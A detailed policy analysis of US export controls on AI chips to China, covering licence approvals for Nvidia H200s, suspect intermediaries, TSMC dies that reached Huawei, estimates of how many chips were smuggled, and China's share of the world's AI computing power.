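The strictest check is on what the chip is, which is the fact least in doubt. Nvidia has little reason to mislabel an H200, and a laboratory can measure one anyway. BIS relies on certificates from the exporter for the buyer's identity, its customers and its links to the army, and the exporter gets much of this information from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts, "using any methods it deems appropriate".

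### Approved, not shipped

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

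Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The applications probably overstate demand, because buyers who expect BIS to approve only part of a request have reason to ask for more than they need. Nvidia asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s in a single application, and BIS had approved 75,000 by May.

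| Chinese buyer | Nvidia H200s approved | AMD MI325Xs approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi (taxi app) | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (video app) | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD (carmaker) | 4,000 | none listed |
| Other buyers | about 308,000 | none |
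| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 |

EconoTimes (2026) gives the figures for each buyer in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, and *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) gives the H200 total. The row for other buyers is the remainder.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) noted. The list doesn't ban exports to these companies, and BIS uses its own definition of a military user. So BIS could lawfully approve these sales, but it is strange for one department to license sales to a company that another considers part of China's military effort.

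Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Mark. That rating could be fair for Alibaba, which wants the chips for itself, but it is hard to believe for every company that would handle them on the way. Officials may also have had too little time to review the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

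Far fewer chips have arrived than were approved. The records, dated 11 May, mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Grunewald estimated on 11 November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China, 7% of the number approved by May. Megaspeed alone had bought more than three times as many Nvidia chips.

A week later Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, twice Grunewald's estimate. Both figures could be right if half the chips had not yet entered mainland China. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

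The 600,000 figure is harder to explain, because at the same price those chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia reported. Most of the chips may still have belonged to Nvidia or to middlemen, or the figure may be too high. If the chips are in Hong Kong, they have already passed the US export check, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details and did not promise any change to H200 sales.

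Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but those companies need more computing power than Chinese factories can supply, so it lets in some American chips and keeps the rest out. For most of 2026, these restrictions probably limited H200 deliveries more than any condition in the American rule did. Beijing could relax them very quickly, and the American licences would then allow a very large shipment.

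### An empty office in Beijing

New Matrix, one of the companies that BIS cleared to handle H200s, was to build the chips into servers. Its registered address is in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish edition of a New York Times report, describes an empty grey shell at that address, with wires hanging where the lights should be. The building's directory did not list the company.

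New Matrix was 17 months old when the report came out on 7 November 2026. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), two of its main owners appear in the corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity fund, and to the fund's founder. BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive semiconductor companies (Mills, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, 2026). Two analysts told the reporters that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with the fund. New Matrix did not respond to the reporters.

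There may be an innocent explanation. Many companies register at an address where nobody works, and two people can have dealt with a blacklisted fund without acting for it. The reporters' findings are also not a government ruling. But a company that assembles AI servers needs a factory with staff and testing equipment, and BIS should have been able to find out where that factory was before approving it.

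In September the same newspaper had also found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, a server company that analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. In July BIS had cleared Maginfra and a subsidiary of the telecoms company ZTE for H200s, according to Forkast. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. The House committee's summary of the licensing records names Maginfra and New Matrix among several firms on Nvidia's applications that may pose a diversion risk.

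A barred user could hide well behind an intermediary like New Matrix. If BIS approves 75,000 chips for Alibaba and a little-known firm assembles the servers, officials will naturally focus on Alibaba. But the assembler receives the chips first, and could send some elsewhere and report the missing ones as faulty. This is similar to the proxy application described earlier, except that the acceptable party on the form is real and the doubtful one is listed further down.

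BIS told the newspaper it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. The hiring is a big increase for an agency that had about a dozen officers abroad in 2024, but it doesn't explain how New Matrix passed. Nvidia replied it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, and that Beijing was strictly limiting H200 imports anyway.

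Checking names against the blacklist would probably not have caught New Matrix, because the list included Wise Road but not New Matrix's owners. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to cover companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the extension two months later as part of a truce with Beijing. The list was also going out of date. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July 2026 that Representative Gregory Meeks had criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

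The reporters found the problem by searching company records and visiting the address. BIS could have searched the records from Washington, but a visit is harder for American officials, who need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China. A simple remedy would be to let only established server builders handle licensed chips, since Alibaba and Tencent do not need a 17-month-old company to assemble their servers.

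### Two million dies

In the second case, the hidden buyer got a factory to make the chips. TSMC has not been allowed to manufacture for Huawei since September 2020. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see how they work, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US government.

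TSMC matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in October 2024. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

By then TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, all of them in Huawei's possession, according to government sources cited in March 2025 by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated almost three million. Neither figure comes from TSMC's records, but they are close enough to suggest the right scale.

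An Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's calculating speed, according to the usual published figures. Two million working processors would therefore equal roughly 650,000 H100s. Some dies would have failed during assembly, so the real figure is lower, but still many times the computing power of the 40,000 H200s that had reached the mainland under licence by November 2026.

The US government acted quickly once it knew. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the rule for chip factories described in the first section. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. These measures did not recover the dies, and listing Sophgo could only prevent further orders through a company that had already been exposed.

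TSMC could have noticed more than an ordinary seller, because a chip factory has the complete design as well as the customer's name and order. This design was for a large AI processor, and Sophgo asked for millions of dies although it had no comparable AI business. The 910B's published performance also gives it a TPP a little over 5,000, above the limit of 4,800, so TSMC arguably needed a licence to make it for any Chinese company, not just Huawei. TSMC could reply that a layout doesn't include a performance score and that factories don't normally investigate the purpose of customers' designs.

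The January 2025 rule introduced a presumption that an unapproved designer's chip is controlled. One way to overcome it is for an approved company to confirm, when it packages the finished chip, that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company can check that, while a factory can do very little to check whether Sophgo is secretly working for Huawei. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster. That makes the designer's ownership matter again, and a front company can lie about who owns it. But the transistor count should still stop a large AI chip from passing as something smaller.

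| Who checked | What they had to establish | What they could examine | What they largely took on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American laboratory | That an H200 performs as described | The chip | Where it would go next |
| Nvidia | That the buyer and its cloud customers are acceptable | Orders and the buyer's paperwork | Who owns the buyer, and who will use the chips |
| BIS | That the sale does not threaten national security | The application, blacklists and company records | What happens at addresses in China |
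| TSMC | That it was not making a banned chip or working for Huawei | The full design and the size of the order | Who had commissioned the design |

TechInsights caught Sophgo by examining a finished Huawei product, a check that none of the gatekeepers in the table carried out. This method works well for Huawei, whose processors are on sale, but poorly for a smuggled H200 in a private data centre, and in this case it came late. Buying and opening rival companies' products costs very little compared with two million dies, so governments and chip factories could sensibly pay to have it done routinely.

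### Whether legal sales displace smuggling

Supporters of licensed sales argue that a company that can buy an H200 legally, with a warranty and technical support, has no reason to pay a smuggler for one. Opponents reply that smugglers will switch to smuggling newer chips that remain banned.

Some arithmetic suggests that both are right, about different chips. Suppose a licensed H200 costs a Chinese buyer $35,000, including the tariff. Nobody should then pay more than that for a smuggled H200, and a smuggler who bought it for $28,000 would have little left after bribes and shipping. But a B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP. A buyer who cares only about calculating speed would pay up to

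$35,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ $80,000

for a smuggled one. If the smuggler can get a B200 for $50,000 in Southeast Asia, up to $30,000 is left for the risk. Licensed sales would ruin the trade in H200s and leave a good business in B200s.

The record so far fits this. Chinese companies could legally buy H20s until April 2025, but the alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and the exports investigated in Operation Gatekeeper began a year later. The chips allegedly smuggled in the Super Micro servers were all much faster than the H20.

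The rush of $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case came soon after the H20 licence requirement. Buyers who had just lost their legal supply could have contributed to it, but the diffusion rule's deadline fell around the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

The H200 policy has hardly tested either argument, because few of the chips have arrived. A company whose 75,000 licensed H200s are stuck in Hong Kong still needs computing power. According to Chinese financing documents reported in November 2026 and described by Grunewald, the AI developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, bought them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the supply of banned chips continued nearly a year after Trump allowed H200 sales.

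A large legal stockpile might make smuggling easier. Once thousands of licensed H200s are running in China, a smuggled one no longer stands out, and its owner may be able to get spare parts and repairs through legitimate channels. BIS could reduce this problem by keeping the serial number and public key of every licensed chip. An inspector could then verify that a chip was on the list, but only if its owner allowed the check.

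Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them, but BIS has just made this harder. Under its November 2026 rule, data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The rule therefore covers operators whose chips are already installed, whom a rule limited to new sales would miss. Customers who lose access to rented chips could make do with Chinese chips, turn to smugglers or apply for licensed H200s, though Beijing is blocking most H200 imports.

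Black-market prices could provide better evidence. If Beijing let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, and the H200's price then fell while the B200's held steady, legal sales would have displaced smuggling of only the older chip. If both prices fell, the supporters' case would be stronger than it appears from the calculations above.

Their argument also holds only if the legal chip keeps up with the banned ones. As Nvidia releases faster chips, the H200 becomes a worse substitute, so the United States would have to license newer models to keep smugglers out of business, weakening the controls each time. In July 2026 the government was already reviewing the B30A, a weaker version of the newer Blackwell chips, according to Forkast. A Senate version of the defence bill would give Congress 30 days to block individual licences.

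## How many chips were smuggled

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so researchers have to infer any total from the ones that investigators and reporters have found. The most thorough attempt is *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, and was 90% confident that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

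The unit measures each chip's peak calculating speed relative to an H100's. An older A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Counting the chips that went missing

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips were smuggled, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. The two should roughly agree because they cover the same chips.

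Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involved a college student and six chips, and the largest, the Super Micro case, involved about 80,000. Together, the cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed.

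To make the downward adjustment, Epoch AI assumed that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall. It used separate ranges for the two largest cases, assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed did too.

The upward adjustment depends on the share of smuggling that has been detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI estimated a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. A note in the same study gives the top of the range as 60%. Its estimates are higher than the rates for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can usually trace earlier shipments.

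A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this one number. Take three-quarters of Super Micro's 141,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the 30,000 from the other ten cases. That makes about 191,000. Multiplying by 0.8 for accuracy leaves 153,000, and

total smuggled = 153,000 ÷ detection rate.

| Detection rate | Total with the discounts | Total if every allegation is true |
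| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Epoch AI's result for this route was a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle column comes close because it uses the same inputs, but it fixes all of them except the detection rate. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the total each time. The median of those totals can differ from the total calculated from each input's middle value.

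### Counting the dealers

The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, describes middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and repair shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 active distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11.

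Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then scaled up for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. Taking the geometric middle of the first two ranges gives

75 vendors × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips.

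A few very large dealers can push the real total well above this. The Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, so for that period Epoch AI allowed for dealers selling 40,000 a year. The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e over the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because the estimate is the product of two very uncertain numbers.

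Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two routes, with more weight on the diversion side. The result, 660,000, is nearer to the resale figure even though diversion had more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. If two dice can each show only 1, 2 or 9, the median roll of each is 2, but the median of their average is 5, because at least one of them usually shows a 9.

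Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, leaving a low end of 290,000 that is higher than the low end of either estimate. That would be reasonable if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but five of the cases appear in both lists, and both estimates rely on much of the same reporting. A low end nearer 200,000 would be safer.

### Why that is a third of China's computing power

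Epoch AI put the alleged cases, almost 300,000 H100e, at about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself. The legal and domestic total must therefore be about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips to both sides of the fraction gives

660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%.

By the same calculation, smuggled chips would account for 19% of the AI computing power inside China at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

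The smuggled share is smaller if rented chips count as China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100e in other countries. Counting them in China's total lowers the smuggled share to about 23%.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is a third of China's total, which is a lot because the export controls are meant to limit that total. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is nearly fair relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales, since the same estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

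### Two other estimates

Grunewald and Fist (2025) published the first serious estimate in the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. In October 2023, they had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their 2025 estimate was about eleven times that figure.

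Grunewald and Fist modelled two pathways. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and ship them to dealers in China. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, order in bulk from server builders or chip makers and send part of each order to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such cloud companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Three companies buying 32,000 chips each and diverting 70% would supply about 67,000 a year.

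They gave a 75% chance that only the first pathway was in use on a large scale, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. The second pathway now looks more important than those odds suggest. Megaspeed is a cloud company, and Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly placed the same kind of bulk orders. If the allegations against them are even half right, a model based mainly on small shell companies probably underestimates the number of smuggled chips, at least for 2025.

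In ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Zakaria used a simulation to extend the estimate to 2025. It estimated that 312,000 H100e were smuggled that year, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. Adding the CNAS figure for 2024 brought the total to 452,000, close to the 460,000 H100e that Zakaria thought China had ever bought legally from foreign companies. The simulation's estimate for 2025 had been 240,000 before the Super Micro charges in March 2026, which raised it by 30%.

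| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | Takes the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The CNAS column shows the model's results as Epoch AI reported them. The estimates are generally closer on the number of chips than on total computing power, because they also make different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67% were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly older A100s, while Epoch AI assumed about 83% were H100s or H200s. Zakaria counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100. Using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure instead would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

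The estimates for 2025 differ on both the number of chips and the share that were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200. Epoch AI assumed that roughly half were Blackwells, which makes its average chip equivalent to 1.7 H100s, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's total for that year is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, with about 92,000 of the difference due to counting more chips and about 76,000 due to assuming better ones. There is some support for Epoch AI's assumption, because the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular banned chip on sale, and most of the chips missing from Megaspeed seem to have been Blackwells.

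The three estimates share sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers and sales volumes for 2024 from CNAS, and thanked Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback. All three also used many of the same newspaper investigations. If the Wall Street Journal's 70 distributors were really 30 people with several online shops each, all three estimates would be too high.

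### What investigators have seen

The best evidence from the Chinese side is probably a Financial Times investigation, which Ars Technica carried in July 2025 as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The reporters found that dealers had sold over $1 billion of banned chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents.

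Four quarters at that rate would total 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of Epoch AI's figure for 2025. The H20 restrictions had also increased demand for smuggled chips, so fewer may have been smuggled in an ordinary quarter. If Epoch AI's median is right, the reporters missed around two-thirds of the trade or more. That is an assumption, though a plausible one, because the largest buyers have no need to talk to journalists.

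Online listings give a similar scale with weaker evidence. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese sites in 2024 and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single chips. Some of the sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single chips. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips.

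Several brokers may advertise the same shipment, and some listings are probably fakes, but the largest deals are unlikely to appear on a public forum. Some of the advertised chips may not be for use in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists, and the listings can support little more than that.

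C4ADS followed individual purchases and reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), such purchases are hard to spot because buyers put a few chips into a large order for many products, often through a regional reseller with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. One state-owned institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform".

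C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers on the Entity List.

At $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would hold about 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it could count only chips named in a document. That must be right, but nobody can tell from 56 chips whether the true number is 50,000 or 500,000. The purchases are more useful as evidence of who is buying, because several of the institutions have ties to China's defence industry.

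Some of those chips may also have entered China legally. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers had acquired nearly 200,000 A100s before the United States restricted the chip in October 2022. A reseller could still have had four of them in 2025. An H100 in China is much better evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia launched that model after the controls began.

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a separate analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling, because a smuggler has reason to lie to Malaysian customs, which has required permits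 for shipping American AI chips since 2025, but less reason to lie to Chinese customs about goods that are legal to sell in China.

At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 chips. Trade figures can also disagree when nothing has been smuggled. For example, Malaysia may record a server as an export to Hong Kong while China records it as coming from Malaysia. Not every server contains AI chips, either. Even so, the gap in the trade figures is the strongest sign that the trade involves many tens of thousands of chips, because it doesn't depend on newspaper reports.

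Seizures have been tiny compared with the gap in the trade figures. In June 2026, Malaysian officers stopped 72 server units worth RM52.9 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipper had declared them as computer components. In October, officers intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap.

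### Two cases hold up most of the total

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list, or 89%. At a 25% detection rate, the estimate counts four H100e for each one investigators find, so any uncertainty about either case is also multiplied by four. The simplified calculation earlier shows the size of this effect.

| Assumption | Total at 25% detection |
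| --- | --- |
| Middle of Epoch AI's range for both cases | 610,000 H100e |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China | 430,000 |
| All 50,000 of them did | 790,000 |
| Only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specified went to China | 370,000 |

The last row is probably too strict. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used the servers it was buying and that most of them went to China. Grunewald calculates that the full $2.5 billion of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. The Megaspeed case is much harder to judge. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the missing chips. If that is true, the total falls by almost a third.

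The allegations are also mostly unproved. The figure of 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case comes from a plea agreement, but those chips make up less than 1% of the list.

The estimate also applies one detection rate to every case, though an order for 50,000 chips is more likely to attract auditors and reporters than a sale of sixty. If investigators found 60% of the smuggling in very large schemes and 10% of the rest, the two big cases would imply about 215,000 H100e of smuggling and the ten small ones 240,000, for a total of 455,000. That is only a quarter lower than the single-rate estimate, but just over half of the smuggling would be in small deals, which customer checks at Nvidia or Super Micro would rarely catch.

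The Financial Times investigation and the Super Micro case very likely include some of the same chips. The $510 million of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China during the same three months that the newspaper investigated, and its reporters often heard about Super Micro machines. Adding the two headline figures would therefore count some chips twice. Epoch AI avoids this by listing the newspaper's $1 billion only as evidence of resale and leaving it out of the diversion total.

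Even with these problems, a total below 100,000 H100e is unlikely. The Super Micro allegations would have to be badly exaggerated, Megaspeed would have to be innocent, investigators would have to have found most of the smuggling already, and the customs gap would need another explanation. The evidence seems to support a total of several hundred thousand, but choosing between 300,000 and a million mostly means guessing what share of smuggling is detected.

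### One broker and 240,000 chips

Epoch AI's estimate predates the disclosures of late 2026. The largest is the claim that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, 50% more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list.

A discovery this large means that less of the trade remains hidden, so adding the broker's chips to the list and multiplying by four again, which would give a total well past a million, would probably be an overestimate. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips already included about 309,000 that nobody had reported. Up to 130,000 of the broker's chips could be Super Micro or Megaspeed chips that were already on the list, since prosecutors now allege that some Super Micro servers were meant for Megaspeed and its customers. That leaves between 110,000 and 240,000 new chips, or 36% to 78% of the 309,000.

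If the claim is true, it fits the existing median fairly well. It would change the low end of the range more, because the chips on the list and the new ones would total at least 267,000, above Epoch AI's low end of 211,000.

However, the claim may cover more than smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) describes a network that supplied Chinese companies with chips or access to their computing power, and notes that the account did not establish how much physically reached China. The estimate should exclude any chips that stayed in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent and any that arrived after 2025.

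Some harder evidence came later, when i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) reported that companies tied to Huang had listed servers of that value in China. It also reported that the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. The servers would account for less than 4% of the $7.5 billion that the 240,000 chips were reportedly worth.

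## What the controls did to China's computing power and AI models

Even if China received every chip in these smuggling estimates, it could still be short of computing power. To judge what the export controls achieved, it helps to compare the computing power Chinese companies can use from all sources with what they would have had without them.

### An eighth of the world's AI computing

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to about 13%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the lowest estimate, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its data in April 2026, and its median estimate of them would raise the share to about 8%.

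Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, about 10% of AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk, which also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (90% range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's supply.

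A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their workloads and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished, but ChinaTalk says the second method involves much more guesswork and both estimates could be wrong.

China had 788 exaflops of AI computing in June 2025, according to official statistics reported in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), and the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, so IDC's figure equals roughly a million H100s. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 million H100e for the chips China had legally imported or made itself. It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

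| Source of China's computing (ChinaTalk) | H100e | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | About 890,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chips rented in other countries | About 1 million | 36% |

The figure for Chinese-made chips is what remains of the 2.8 million after subtracting the other three.

### Almost half of it smuggled or rented

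Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing dates from November 2026. ChinaTalk's figures, which run to the end of 2025, give a similar answer:

(452,000 + 1,000,000) ÷ 2,800,000 ≈ 52%.

China's other supplies have grown since then. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, and a few tens of thousands of H200s have arrived under licence. Adding these lowers the share to about 39% if smuggling stopped at the start of 2026, or roughly 45% if it continued at its 2025 pace, so "almost half" looks about right.

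The amount of rented computing is the least certain figure because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Smuggling and rental together would have supplied 45% of China's computing at the end of 2025 using the lowest estimate, and 87% using the highest.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide more than twice as much computing power as smuggled ones. Most of the renting was legal, so better enforcement of the existing rules would not have stopped it. The US government was slow to measure it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that officials were mapping how Chinese AI companies rent chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a strong model from Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

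Before BIS restricted large-scale rental in November, China's access to computing power was expected to grow quickly. The South China Morning Post put it at about a million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The new rule may prevent much of that growth. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has told manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects. These reports are only weeks old, but such a sharp reaction suggests the rule covers a large business.

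Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and should sell 5.9 million in 2026.

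The gap in computing power is much wider, because Huawei's chips are weaker. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output in 2026 is 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

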